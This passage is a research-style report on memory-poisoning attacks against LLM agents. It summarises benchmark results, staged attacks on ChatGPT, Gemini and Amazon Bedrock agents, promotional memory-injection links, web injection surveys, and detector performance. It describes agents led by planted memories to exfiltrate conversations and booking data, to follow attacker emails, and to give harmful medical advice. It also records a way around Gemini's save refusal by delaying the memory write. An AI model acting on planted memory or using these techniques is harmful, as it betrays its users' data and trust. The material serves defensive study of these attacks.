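The 93 sequences contain 802 tasks. The agent meets the planted text in 93 of them, which leaves 709 later tasks. The percentages imply that A-MEM returned planted content in 637 of the 709 and that the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 149 of those 637. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of later tasks affected:

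0.8984 × 0.2339 = 0.210, or about 21%.

Graphiti returned planted content in 237 of the 709 tasks, and the agent acted on it in 55 of those 237:

0.3343 × 0.2321 = 0.078, or about 7.8%.

Once the planted text was in the context window, the model acted on it almost equally often with either system. Nearly all of the difference between 21% and 7.8% comes from how often each system retrieved the planted text.

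Both systems kept at least a fragment of the planted text in more than 98% of runs, so storage doesn't explain the difference. In one banking sequence, Graphiti had stored the text word for word in an episode, but its search returns short facts about how things are related, and those facts didn't include the planted text. Memora's search may find a harmless fact, follow the link to the episode it came from, and return whatever else that episode contains.

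Mem0 lost more of the planted content at the start, when its model extracted facts from the session, and kept any of it in only 60.75% of runs. When Yang and colleagues refined the planted text for each memory system, the share of later tasks affected rose by about 2 to 31 percentage points in all five.

### Persistence and propagation

A false note can come back in its original form or through newer notes that repeat it. To tell these apart, Yang and colleagues compared memory just before and just after the session with the planted text, and counted any entry that carried planted content just after the session as an original. They call it persistence when a later session retrieves an original. They call it propagation when later sessions write new entries containing the planted content, or add it to harmless entries, and the agent then retrieves one of those entries.

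In the earlier example, the agent's memory contains a false note about where to forward invoices. If the agent follows the note in March, the memory system records that the March invoice went to the attacker's address. In April the agent may retrieve that record, with or without the original note.

Of the A-MEM sessions that retrieved planted content, 60.28% retrieved only originals, 8.01% only newer entries, and 31.71% both. Newer entries therefore appeared in almost 40% of these sessions, compared with about 18% for Graphiti.

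Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries can make an instruction look like an established requirement. The false posts on MissClaw had a similar advantage when every commenter agreed, but here the agent creates the agreement itself by recording its own earlier mistake. Planted content may spread further in practice than these figures indicate, because MemoryDojo leaves retrieved memories out of the session record. In the benchmark, planted content spreads only if the agent says or does something with it. A product that saves whole transcripts would also copy notes that the agent had read and ignored.

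Letta is unusual in the table because the attack affected nearly the same share of its later tasks (15.30%) as of its sequences (16.67%). When the attack worked in a sequence, it therefore probably worked on most of that sequence's later tasks. This fits Letta's design, since text in the core block loads in every session, while text in the archives loads only when it matches a search. With A-MEM, the attack reached many more sequences but affected fewer later tasks in each affected sequence, three or four on average compared with about seven for Letta.

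### What a long history changes

A planted instruction about one kind of work has less effect on other kinds. In the mixed sequences with Memora, it affected 24.04% of later tasks in its own area and 3.24% of tasks in other areas. Memora retrieved the instruction for 83.98% of related tasks and 71.24% of unrelated ones, so the smaller effect on unrelated tasks came mostly from the model, which usually did not follow instructions irrelevant to its task, such as one about bank transfers when it was booking a hotel.

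For the sequences with a long history, Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with an average of 48 harmless conversations, or about 500 messages. They then ran each of the 31 mixed sequences once for each of the attacker's four aims, apparently with the refined text. With many more entries in memory, every system retrieved the planted content less often.

With Memora, the attack affected only 5.32% of later tasks (138 of 2,596) but 45.16% of sequences (56 of 124). The second figure is higher because a sequence has about 21 later tasks on average and counts as affected if at least one of them is. Affected sequences contained about two and a half affected tasks each, on average. If the 138 tasks had been scattered at random, about 59% of the sequences would have contained at least one.

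Which rate matters more depends on the harm. If the agent recommends the wrong hotel, the user may lose a little each time, so the share of tasks is a fair measure. If it sends money or private files to a stranger, doing so once may cause serious harm, so the share of sequences is closer to what the user should worry about.

With the history, the attack on Letta had no effect on later tasks. In the same mixed sequences without the history, it had affected 14.29% of later tasks and 37.90% of sequences. Letta with the history still stored planted content in about 96% of runs, but it retrieved that content in only 7.94% of later tasks, compared with 55.66% without the history, and the agent never acted on it. Yang and colleagues think existing memories may influence what Letta promotes to the core block and how it summarises new material, which would leave the planted text in the archives.

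Another test supports this explanation. Planting the refined text halfway through a single-area sequence instead of at the beginning cut the share of later tasks affected with Letta from 46.26% to 6.65%, the largest drop of the five systems. In both tests, Letta seems to have resisted the attack because its memory already contained other content, and a new user would not have that protection. Zero successes in 124 runs is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

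### Why Hermes was easier to poison than OpenClaw

Dash and colleagues compared two whole agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, instead of several memory systems inside one agent. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 attack cases covering their six attack classes. In each case, the agent does a task that involves hostile content, and the researchers then check what it saved. In a second session, a user asks about a related subject. Both agents ran on the same open model, GPT-OSS-120B, with their default prompts and memory settings.

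OpenClaw stored the planted content in 34.25% of cases on average, and the content influenced the later session in 17.40% of successful writes. For Hermes, the figures were 66.67% and 64.70%. Across the five attack classes that both agents faced, the content was stored and then influenced the later session in an average of about 5% of cases for OpenClaw and 44% for Hermes.

Dash and colleagues attribute the difference in storage to the agents' rules about what to save. Hermes has more permissive rules, and it condenses its memory at a limit of only 2,200 characters, which hostile content can easily fill. The rules matter most when the content looks ordinary. Hermes stored 64.50% of false statements presented as plain facts, while OpenClaw stored 8.33%. But OpenClaw stored 67.89% of instructions that took effect when the user agreed to something, though only 13.79% of the stored ones influenced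 the later session.

The difference in later influence probably comes from how memory loads. Hermes copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so the planted entry is always in the model's context. Dash and colleagues report that OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the agent decides to search, but according to OpenClaw's documentation, the long-term file loads automatically. Some of OpenClaw's advantage may therefore depend on whether the agent wrote the entry to that file or to a daily note.

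*MemSecBench* found a much smaller gap between the two agents than the comparison above. It ran 310 cases on both agents with their built-in memory and three newer models, and the full attack succeeded in an average of 52% of cases on OpenClaw and 53% on Hermes. In the case that *MemSecBench* reproduces in full, the user tells the agent to draw lessons from some documents and commit them to long-term memory, so it hardly matters how freely the agent saves things on its own. In another case, the later request tells the agent to search its memory, which removes most of the advantage of not loading memory automatically. This helps reconcile the two benchmarks, since Hermes looks much worse when the agent has to decide for itself whether to save and search, but about the same when the user asks for both.

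*MemSecBench* also replaced the agents' built-in memory with other memory systems. On OpenClaw, switching to Mem0 lowered the full attack's success rate by 4.2 to 13.5 percentage points across all three models. On Hermes with the model MiniMax-M3, the same switch raised the success rate from 34.8% to 48.7%. Whether Mem0 made the attack less successful therefore depended on the agent using it.

### Entries that do harm together or later

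In MemoryDojo and MPBench, a single entry usually contains everything the attack needs. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also tests entries that look harmless when the agent saves them. It has 1,227 hand-reviewed cases and covers ten models and three ways of storing text.

In 353 cases, a single entry is false or harmful on its own. In 253, several entries do harm only in combination. For example, one note might record that a company has two servers for releasing software, another that the new server is faster, and a third might list an attacker's address as the new server's. In the remaining 621 cases, a single entry takes effect only in a certain situation. For example, an instruction to send a copy of the monthly financial report to an outside address might take effect only when someone asks for the report.

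Without defences, the models gave the attacker's intended answer in 45.37% of tests with a single harmful entry, 51.73% with entries that worked in combination, and 76.72% with entries that waited for a trigger. Gao and colleagues stored every planted entry in these runs, so the figures cover only retrieval and action and are not comparable with rates that include storage. In the trigger cases, the test question always supplied the trigger.

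The most direct attack worked least often, likely in part because a single false fact often contradicts a correct one that is also in memory, so the model has to choose between them. By contrast, a rule about the monthly report may not contradict anything.

The combined attack has a different weakness, since it needs the search to return all the necessary pieces at once. In the main tests, the search returned only three entries. When Gao and colleagues varied that number, the combined attack gained the most from increasing it, and its success began to climb steeply at two entries. To check that the pieces caused the corrupted answers, they removed the pieces from the retrieved text and asked the same questions again, which corrected 88.9% of those answers.

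How the software stored text made a moderate difference to the attacks' success. They succeeded in 67.91% of tests when it kept each message whole, 63.14% when it kept messages along with summaries of them, and 56.58% when it split everything into separate facts. Splitting a message can separate a false claim from the words that would have made the search find it. In MemoryDojo, too, the two least affected systems, Mem0 and Graphiti, are the ones that return short facts instead of whole sessions.

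### Whether useful memory is easier to poison

Dash and colleagues conclude that agents that save and retrieve memories more freely, to do better on long tasks, are "proportionally easier to poison". Their results can't establish this, because they compared only two agents and measured how easy each was to poison but not how useful its memory was.

Yang and colleagues measured both in the runs with a long history. After each sequence, they asked the agent a question about one of the earlier harmless conversations.

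| Memory system | Questions about earlier conversations answered correctly | Later tasks affected by the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 76.86% | 4.66% |
| Memora | 75.00% | 5.32% |
| Graphiti | 70.16% | 1.54% |
| Letta | 65.22% | 0.00% |
| Mem0 | 64.41% | 2.58% |

The two systems with the best recall were also the most affected, as the claim predicts. The other three don't fit it as well. Graphiti did better than Mem0 on both measures, and Letta recalled about as much as Mem0 without being affected at all. But the recall scores come from only 31 different questions, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

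Zang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory*, using 200 questions that an agent could answer only with information from an earlier session. In half of the runs, another session had also planted information supporting a wrong answer. They separately varied how much the agent stored, how it maintained its memory and how much it retrieved, using eleven models.

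Retrieving more memory entries can make an agent's answers more accurate, but it can also make attacks more successful. Zang and colleagues raised the number of retrieved entries from one to seven on four existing memory systems. Without an attack, correct answers rose from 25–29% to 53–64%. With an attack, the share of answers that matched the attacker's choice rose from 5–12% to 36–54%. Search ranks entries by relevance to the question, and a planted entry on the right subject is just as relevant as a true one.

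With the planted entry in memory, correct answers fell from 21–25% with one retrieved entry to 10–19% with seven. The usual advice to give the model more context therefore depends on the memory being free of planted entries.

Mem0 kept 36.5% of the information it received and LangMem, another memory package, kept 74.5%, but accuracy on the questions was almost the same, at 53.3% with Mem0 and 52.8% with LangMem. The attack succeeded 32.6% of the time with Mem0 and 47.3% with LangMem, so LangMem's extra notes brought more risk and no visible benefit, at least on these questions.

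Which information a system stores seems to matter more than how much it stores. In one set of tests, Zang and colleagues had a model rank information by its likely future use and stored only the top half. The agent then answered 43–47% of questions correctly, and the attack succeeded 2–8% of the time. When they stored a random half instead, the agent answered only 16% correctly. When they stored everything, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time.

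Maintaining the memory also reduced risk with little loss of accuracy. All four systems have a built-in process that updates stored entries or resolves conflicts between them, and switching it on lowered the attack's success rate by 11 to 25 percentage points. Without an attack, the share of correct answers fell by at most 3.9 points, and with Mem0 it rose slightly. For LangMem, the attack's success rate dropped from 47.3% to 22.5%, while the share of correct answers dropped by half a point.

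A more useful memory is not necessarily easier to poison. When an agent retrieves more entries, usefulness does trade off against resistance to poisoning, because the same search finds both the true entry and the planted one. The trade-off is much weaker when an agent stores more, because many of the extra notes are useful only to an attacker.

Even for retrieval, the trade-off depends on the task. Gao and colleagues found that clean accuracy was very low when the agent retrieved nothing and levelled off once it retrieved a single entry, while the attacks kept getting more effective as it retrieved more. Their questions mostly needed one fact, whereas Zang and colleagues' questions often needed several. A developer whose agent mostly looks up single preferences could probably retrieve fewer entries and lose very little accuracy.

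Large memories can cause problems even without an attacker. In tests of office assistants and of agents similar to OpenClaw, *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found that agents with memory broke rules more often than agents without it, and that the problem grew as ordinary content accumulated. In the office assistants, this happened because information from one context turned up in another. The design choices most closely linked to the problem were how widely the agent searched its memory and how heavily it summarised.

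### Why the rankings may not carry over

The same memory product can work differently from one benchmark to another. In MemoryDojo, Mem0 extracted facts from each session, and much of the planted content was lost at that step. *MemSecBench* connected Mem0 so that it skips extraction and saves the submitted text directly. This difference may help explain why the benchmarks disagree about whether Mem0 or A-MEM is more affected. Mem0 was less affected than A-MEM in MemoryDojo and in the tests by Zang and colleagues. In *MemSecBench*, it was less affected on OpenClaw but more affected on Hermes with all three models.

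Retrieval settings can matter as much as the choice of product. In tests by Zang and colleagues, raising the number of entries Mem0 returned from one to seven increased the attack's success rate from 4.7% to 36.1%. When all four systems returned five entries, the best and worst differed by only about 15 percentage points. Yang and colleagues kept each system's own retrieval method, so A-MEM returned 5 notes, Graphiti 10 facts and Mem0 up to 20.

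Changing the model can also reverse a ranking. With the same refined text, the attack affected 46.26% of Letta's later tasks and 29.76% of Memora's on GPT-5.6-Luna, but 4.94% and 48.66% respectively on GPT-5.4-mini. Graphiti was the least affected system on all four models Yang and colleagues tested, which makes its result the most reliable of the five. MPBench used only one model, and none of these benchmarks included the strongest models available in late 2026.

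Most of the scores also depend on a language model's judgement. MemoryDojo used GPT-5.6-Luna both to run the agent in the main tests and to search its memory for planted content, and counted even a fragment as a successful write. Zang and colleagues' judge had 91% agreement with five human experts. Gao and colleagues instead used a fixed rule that compares the words of an answer with the expected ones. The rule agreed with people on nearly all clear cases, but in a sample of 800 answers, it labelled 63 as corrupted that people had considered ambiguous, so the reported attack rates may be somewhat high.

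All the tasks were simulated, and some of the simplifications could have made the attacks look weaker. For email, Slack and web pages, MPBench put the hostile content in a block labelled as outside data and told the agent not to trust it, but a real inbox has no such label. Other simplifications could have made the attacks look stronger. In MemoryDojo, nobody corrects the agent between tasks, even after it sends $10 to a stranger.

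## What has been seen in deployed products

Demonstrations of memory poisoning and attempts at it are both well documented. A researcher who plants a false memory in their own ChatGPT account demonstrates that the product allows it. A company makes an attempt when it publishes a link designed to make strangers' AI assistants remember the company, although the link may not work. Confirmed harm would require a real user whose assistant stored planted content, later acted on it and left the user worse off. This is much harder to establish, partly because of how memory works.

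### ChatGPT

In May 2024, soon after OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested whether outside content could write to this memory. His *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection* (2024) reports that the result depended on how the content reached ChatGPT. A Google document worked easily. ChatGPT saved each item in the document's list as a separate memory and used the memories in a new conversation. An uploaded image also worked. ChatGPT read hostile text on a web page but at first refused to save anything, and Rehberger got past the refusal only some of the time. A single injection could add dozens of false memories or delete all the real ones.

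ChatGPT showed a "Memory updated" notice above its answer, which the user could click to see what had changed. OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue", which meant it did not consider the behaviour a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed, because outside text could now change the user's stored profile and, through it, every later conversation.

A few months later, Rehberger's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory* (2024) showed a more serious attack, in which the planted memory was an instruction to send the user's conversations to an outside server. In the demonstration on ChatGPT's Mac app, ChatGPT only had to read a hostile page once at the user's request. From then on, the app sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to the server, even in new conversations, and the user saw nothing unusual.

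The attack leaked data through images that ChatGPT displayed, a method OpenAI had known about since April 2023. OpenAI added a check to the web version that December, but the Mac app had no effective check until September 2024, about three months after Rehberger reported the full attack. The fix stopped the leak but not the memory writes, and Rehberger warned that attackers could still use a website or document to plant any memories they wanted. CyberGuy's *How a researcher hacked ChatGPT's memory to expose a major security flaw* quotes a statement in which OpenAI called prompt injection "an area of ongoing research" and said it deals with new techniques as they emerge.

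Other researchers continued to find ways to alter ChatGPT's memories. In December 2024, the security company Tenable contacted OpenAI about a method that used ordinary web comments. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT "Command Memories" Injection via SearchGPT*, an attacker could leave instructions in the comments on a popular site, which could alter the saved memories of anyone who asked ChatGPT to summarise the page. Tenable wrote in the advisory that OpenAI had not yet deployed a solution. Tenable's later *HackedGPT* lists persistence among seven vulnerabilities and attack techniques.

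By autumn 2025, OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using memory in a chat after that chat had used a connected service such as Gmail. But the security company Radware found in *ZombieAgent* that a chat could still read memory first and then use the service. In its demonstration, a file that the user shared planted two standing rules in memory. One told ChatGPT to look up an email from the attacker and follow its instructions before answering anything. The other told it to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. Radware also altered a user's stored medical history, and ChatGPT then gave harmful medical advice.

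Radware reported the problem on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Radware doesn't say which part of the attack the fix blocked. The fix probably did not stop documents from planting memories in general, because Pulipaka and colleagues reported in 2026 that they had got false memories into the live product. OpenAI seems to have closed several specific routes for data to leave ChatGPT, but outside text can still get into its memory.

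### Gemini

Google's Gemini had a stronger protection when Rehberger tested it in late 2024. It generally would not use sensitive tools, including the one that saves memories, while processing an outsideard document. *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025) describes how he got around this by delaying the save. The document's instructions took effect only when the user replied to Gemini's summary with an ordinary word such as "yes", and Gemini then treated the save as the user's request. Dash and colleagues would call this conditional command insertion.

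Gemini stored that the user was 102 years old, liked ice cream and cookies, and believed the earth was flat. When Rehberger asked about the user's age, Gemini gave the false one. Rehberger chose silly facts, but an invented allergy or bank would have been just as easy to store.

Google rated the problem as an abuse-related risk with low likelihood and low impact. The low likelihood rating is reasonable, since the user has to bring a hostile document into the conversation, keep the conversation going and overlook the notice Gemini shows when it saves something. Rehberger accepted that such attacks might be infrequent but argued that the effect on an individual could still be significant.

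Google had made a similar choice after an earlier attack that used the same delayed method. Techzine reports that the company limited Gemini's ability to display links, which removed the known way of getting data out, but took no further steps against the method itself.

Rehberger promised to update the post if Google fixed the memory problem, and the post mentions no fix. This is only weak evidence that Gemini still has the problem, because companies sometimes add protections without announcing them, as OpenAI appears to have done for web pages before Rehberger's first test.

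### Amazon Bedrock

The chat assistants saved memories during the conversation. In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated an attack on the summary an agent writes after the conversation ends. The group built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service companies use to make their own agents, and kept Amazon's default prompts.

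The user gave the assistant a link to a malicious page. The assistant read the page and answered normally, because the hidden text was aimed at the model that would later summarise the session. Amazon's default prompt for that model includes an instruction never to forget any detail of the conversation, which contains the full text of any page the assistant has fetched. The model's summary included the user's goals, the assistant's actions and, under an invented heading, the attacker's instructions.

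Several days later, the user came back to book a trip. Bedrock loaded the summary into the new session as part of the system instructions, where a model is especially likely to follow it. The assistant booked the trip correctly and also sent the booking details to the attacker's server, but the user saw only the successful booking.

Amazon told Unit 42 that customers can easily prevent this by turning on Bedrock's guardrail against prompt attacks, which Unit 42 had left off. Unit 42 agreed that the platform had no vulnerability and described the problem as an unsolved weakness of language models. It doesn't report testing the guardrail or give a success rate for the attack. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products of the kind Unit 42 recommends, as does Amazon.

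Amazon treats the attack as a matter of configuration and has not patched it, so an agent built the same way with the guardrail off may well still be exposed. Bedrock lets developers keep memories for up to 365 days, so a planted instruction could remain stored for months before a request triggers it.

### Businesses that ask to be remembered

Researchers staged all of those attacks. In a February 2026 study, Microsoft counted attempts by other people. From 60 days of email traffic, its researchers reviewed links that open an AI assistant with a message already filled in. They found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, that tried to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes.

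Most of the links sat behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons. The most aggressive prompts were written to store a whole sales pitch, including product features, instead of just naming the company as a trusted source. Several promoted health or financial sites, one promoted a web address easily confused with a better-known one, and one came from a security vendor.

Every sender was a real business, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers among them. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools and website plugins that their makers advertise as a way to get cited by AI. Many people who installed such a button may have thought of it as ordinary marketing.

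The study counted attempts to change memory, not successful changes. Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked or how many assistants saved anything. It says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours previously reported in its own Copilot no longer worked. The count also misses any button whose link never appeared in the emails the study examined. The figure of 50 therefore can't be used to calculate how often such prompts change memory, and it may be well below the number in use.

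Microsoft illustrates the danger with an invented example in which a finance chief clicks a summary button and, weeks later, commits millions to a cloud supplier on an assistant's advice. Microsoft says this "isn't a thought experiment", but that is true only of the links behind such buttons.

The assistant receives the prompt from these links as the user's own message, unlike hostile text on a web page. Software that labels web content as untrusted would therefore label this prompt as coming from the user, and a provenance record would name the wrong author. The user clicked the button, but they agreed only to a summary and never saw the rest of the prompt.

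A stored endorsement can also help people other than the business that planted it. Microsoft points out that many of the sites have comment sections or forums, and an assistant that trusts a site may also trust visitors' posts there. If an assistant had saved the home-networking forum as an authoritative source, it would already have a reason to trust the false claim about the Tarn 5 router.

Reflectiz, a company that sells website monitoring, later found two more businesses using such buttons. One sells software for managing users' consent, and its summary buttons contained instructions for assistants to mark its site as a source of expertise without asking the user. The other sells web security and invited readers of its competitor comparisons to get a second opinion from an AI. The button sent the AI instructions to rely only on the company's page and to save the company as a trusted source.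 Reflectiz gives no new total and doesn't report checking whether any assistant followed the instructions.

The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, compares the practice to search-engine optimisation, in which companies adjust their pages to rank higher in search results, and predicts that it will be "big business". One reader objected that it was closer to making a request in the user's name. Both comparisons are partly right, since the practice has the same aim as search marketing but also alters the user's own settings, which a search ranking doesn't. Reflectiz treats a slanted question in a link as aggressive marketing that affects one answer, and distinguishes it from an unseen request to remember the company, which affects later answers too.

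### What agents meet on the open web

Much larger surveys have looked for hostile text on web pages, though not for its effects on memory. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches, individually or in groups, to remove tutorials and news articles. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

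The table shows who had put them there.

| Who placed the text | Injections | Pages | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors, such as people posting job advertisements | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, in comments and posts | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

Very few of the injections are in comments and posts, but these appear on 81 of the 285 sites, or 28%. A site operator can put the same text on thousands of pages at once, while a commenter usually adds it to one. For an agent that reads many different forums, the number of sites may matter more than the number of injections.

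Much of this text was not meant to harm users. In a set of 15,387 injections that also drew on two other search services, the most common template told the model to return random numbers. Thousands of others were meant to keep AI systems from using a site's content or to expose automated visitors. About 1,500 were meant to manipulate someone's reputation. One site had text on 540 pages telling AI systems to treat it as the authoritative source on its subject and trust no other. The businesses Microsoft identified wanted something similar, but they also told AI systems to remember it.

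Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models followed the injections when summarising pages, in 5,200 trials with 13 models. The compliance rate peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. These figures cover a single session, and the models had no memory to write to.

The survey would have missed the Tarn 5 post because the post contains no command. The researchers report that 99% of the injections they found tried to override the model's task directly, but they searched mostly for phrases that do this, so they would have found few injections of any other kind. The survey therefore can't be used to estimate how many plausible falsehoods people have written for agents to read.

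Google also scanned Common Crawl and noted that the archive leaves out most social media because it skips sites that require a login or forbid automated copying. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Google saw malicious injections rise 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint, which did its own search, found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint found the same templates on several sites, which suggests that people are sharing tools.

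The best evidence about social content comes from moderators of Reddit communities about dietary supplements. After a draft of *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) became public, they acknowledged that bad actors were already trying to influence research agents through posts. The study's tests suggest that such attempts can work. When researchers planted about 13 words in the search-result preview of a single page, three research systems mentioned the planted content in 22% to 37% of cases. These rates measure mentions within a single report, not in later sessions, but an agent that saved the report would also save any planted content in it.

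An observer of a live site such as Moltbook faces a similar limit. They can see the public posts an agent could read there and some of what agents say to one another in replies, but not the notes those agents keep on their owners' computers.

### Why harm is hard to confirm

Counting entries in an incident database can overstate the number of victims, because an entry may describe a demonstration. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists Rehberger's Gemini demonstration under the title *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025), but the memory he corrupted was in a subscription bought for the test. The entry's AI-generated summary also calls the corruption permanent, although Gemini's users can open a page that lists what it has saved.

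The other reports do not identify a victim either. Radware and Unit 42 staged their attacks, and neither Microsoft nor Reflectiz identifies a user who received worse advice because of a button. Cisco's MemoryTrap showed that a hostile software project could change a coding agent's memory, but this was also a researchers' finding. According to Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2026*, attackers already target AI systems to run malicious commands and steal computing capacity and data. Memory could play a part in any of these, but the report's headline findings do not single it out. In November 2026, O'Flaherty's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* quoted a threat-intelligence specialist who still described the danger as something that "may" happen weeks after the content is planted.

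An investigator tracing a poisoned memory would have to connect two sessions that could be months apart. They would need the hostile page as it was when the agent read it, a record of the memory being saved, the stored entry, and the later session that used it. By then the page may have changed or disappeared. The entry may not help much either. In 2024, Rehberger noticed that ChatGPT gave each memory a date other than the day it was saved, so a user could not simply match that date against their browsing history.

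Some systems keep the necessary records. Bedrock can log every prompt and response, and its tracing feature shows how an agent used its memory. But these logs are for developers, who need a reason to check them. In Unit 42's demonstration, the agent booked the trip as requested, so a user would have had no reason to report a problem. According to a text reposted on the site RedGem, memory lets an attacker stage an attack over time, and investigation becomes harder once the effects appear outside their original context.

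Microsoft and Rehberger both give users the usual advice to delete suspicious memories. This is sensible for the user, but it makes incidents harder to investigate because it destroys the best evidence of what happened. An investigator would then have only the user's recollection of the suspicious memory.

The harm from commercial poisoning may go unnoticed. A person whose assistant steers them to the second-best accounting software is worse off, but they can't compare their purchase with the one they would otherwise have made. Even if they found the stored recommendation, they might assume they had asked for it.

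The lack of a documented victim in these reports is therefore weak evidence that people are safe. It is no better as evidence of widespread hidden harm, since an attack that mostly failed would also leave no documented victim.

### Who is responsible

OpenAI, Google and Amazon each had a different reason for not treating memory writes as ordinary vulnerabilities. OpenAI filed the 2024 report under model safety, Google considered the attack unlikely and minor, and Amazon said its customers could turn on a protection.

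This position has some merit. A software vulnerability is usually a specific mistake that a developer can correct, whereas no current model reliably separates instructions from data. If every successful injection counted as a vulnerability, the list of vulnerabilities would never be empty and would do little to help customers choose a product. Users also have some control, since they decide which documents to share and can inspect or turn off memory.

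Rehberger argues that product design matters most. A document may mislead the model, but the surrounding software lets the model write to memory without asking the user and loads the result into later conversations. Rehberger recommended that vendors require the user's confirmation before saving a memory once outside content has entered the chat. Only vendors can make this change, and it would not improve the model's ability to detect hostile text.

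Amazon's position is harder to defend when the unsafe setting is the default than when a customer has switched off a protection. In April 2026, Unit 42 reported another problem, in Amazon's AgentCore platform. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'*, the platform's starter toolkit automatically created permissions that let any agent read and poison the memory of every other agent in the same account. Amazon replied that these permissions "should never be used in a production system". That may be good advice, but the people who use a starter toolkit are the least likely to know it.

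The vendors' fixes also show that they treat data leaks as urgent. OpenAI fixed the leak in its Mac app but not the memory writes, and Google restricted links in Gemini but did not fix the delayed commands. Stopping leaks makes sense when an attacker wants the user's data, but it does nothing about a false medical history or a planted recommendation. Those attacks succeed once the assistant saves the planted content and uses it.

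## Tests of detection

Detecting a false memory before the agent acts on it prevents harm. A check can run when the text arrives, when the agent saves it, while it is in the store, when a search returns it, or just before the agent acts. The timing determines what information the check can use. *The Price of Safety* (2026) similarly sorts defences into checks on writes, checks on what a search returns, and checks just before a memory affects a decision.

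| Point | What a detector can examine | What it compares that with | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming text | One document, email or link | Wording typical of attacks | A falsehood in ordinary wording |
| Memory write | The note the agent wants to save | Rules, and sometimes existing notes | Notes that do harm only together or later |
| Stored collection | Every saved entry | Earlier copies, or what the user knows | Plausible notes saved in the normal way |
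| Retrieval | The few entries a search returned | One another | A false note with nothing to contradict it |
| Later action | What the agent does or is about to do | The user's request, or a pattern of tool use | Bad advice that involves no unusual action |

Two rates describe how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Neither rate is enough alone, because a detector could catch every attack by flagging everything or avoid every false alarm by flagging nothing.

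### Incoming text

Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection defences on cases from MPBench. They ran all four as supplied, then retrained or adapted three of them for memory poisoning and ran those three again.

| Defence | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Detection rate after retraining | False-alarm rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 47.67% | 5.33% |
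| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | Not reported | Not reported |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 61.00% | 8.67% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 61.60% | 2.67% |

As supplied, DataFilter flagged harmless text more than twice as often as hostile text, and CommandSans flagged both at almost the same rate. PromptArmor, which uses a language model with 70 billion parameters as its guard, did best. It caught 84.44% of strong-signal cases, such as instructions to remember something, but only 42.50% of weak-signal cases, such as plausible false facts. Its overall rate therefore depends on the mix of cases, and the published percentages fit a sample of 180 strong-signal and 120 weak-signal cases. For an attacker who planted only plausible false facts, 42.50% would be a better guide than the overall rate.

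Retraining did little to improve detection overall. PromptArmor got slightly worse, while CommandSans improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms, though it still flagged about one harmless text in twelve. PIGuard's detection of weak-signal cases rose from 18.34% to 46.66%, but it raised sixteen times as many false alarms. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural and not due to training data. PIGuard's gain is some evidence against this, although it may only have learned the style of the benchmark's invented facts, which a real attacker would not necessarily use.

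A text classifier learns which words and sentence patterns tend to appear in attacks, and a plausible false fact contains none of them. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) gives the example of a user with 20 Spotify playlists and a planted exchange in which the assistant says the user has 15. Swapping the two numbers leaves the grammar, tone and vocabulary unchanged, so only someone who knows how many playlists the user has can tell which version is false. Karunanidhi points out that a filter that already had the correct number would make the memory unnecessary.

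A detector with web access could check some facts, such as how long the Tarn 5 router gets updates. But it would have to run a search for every claim the agent is about to store, and it couldn't check private information such as the user's playlists.

### How many alerts are real

Poisoned documents are presumably rare, and rarity makes even a low false-alarm rate expensive. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 documents, 10 of them poisoned. At PromptArmor's rates, the filter catches about 7 of the 10 and misses 3. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless documents, or about 100. The share of alerts that are real is

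(10 × 0.6767) / (10 × 0.6767 + 9,990 × 0.01) ≈ 0.063,

or roughly one in sixteen. Someone who checks every alert would clear about fifteen harmless documents for each poisoned one, and might well start to skim.

PIGuard would give this person fewer alerts to check, about 4 real and 33 false, but it would miss 6 of the 10 poisoned documents. If all 10 contained plausible facts, PromptArmor would catch about 4, and only 1 in 25 of its alerts would be real.

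PromptArmor's 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain. MPBench has 2,997 harmless cases, but every published false-alarm rate matches a whole number of errors out of 300, so the 1% may come from only three errors. That result would fit a true rate of about 0.3% to 3%, or about 30 to 300 false alarms in the example.

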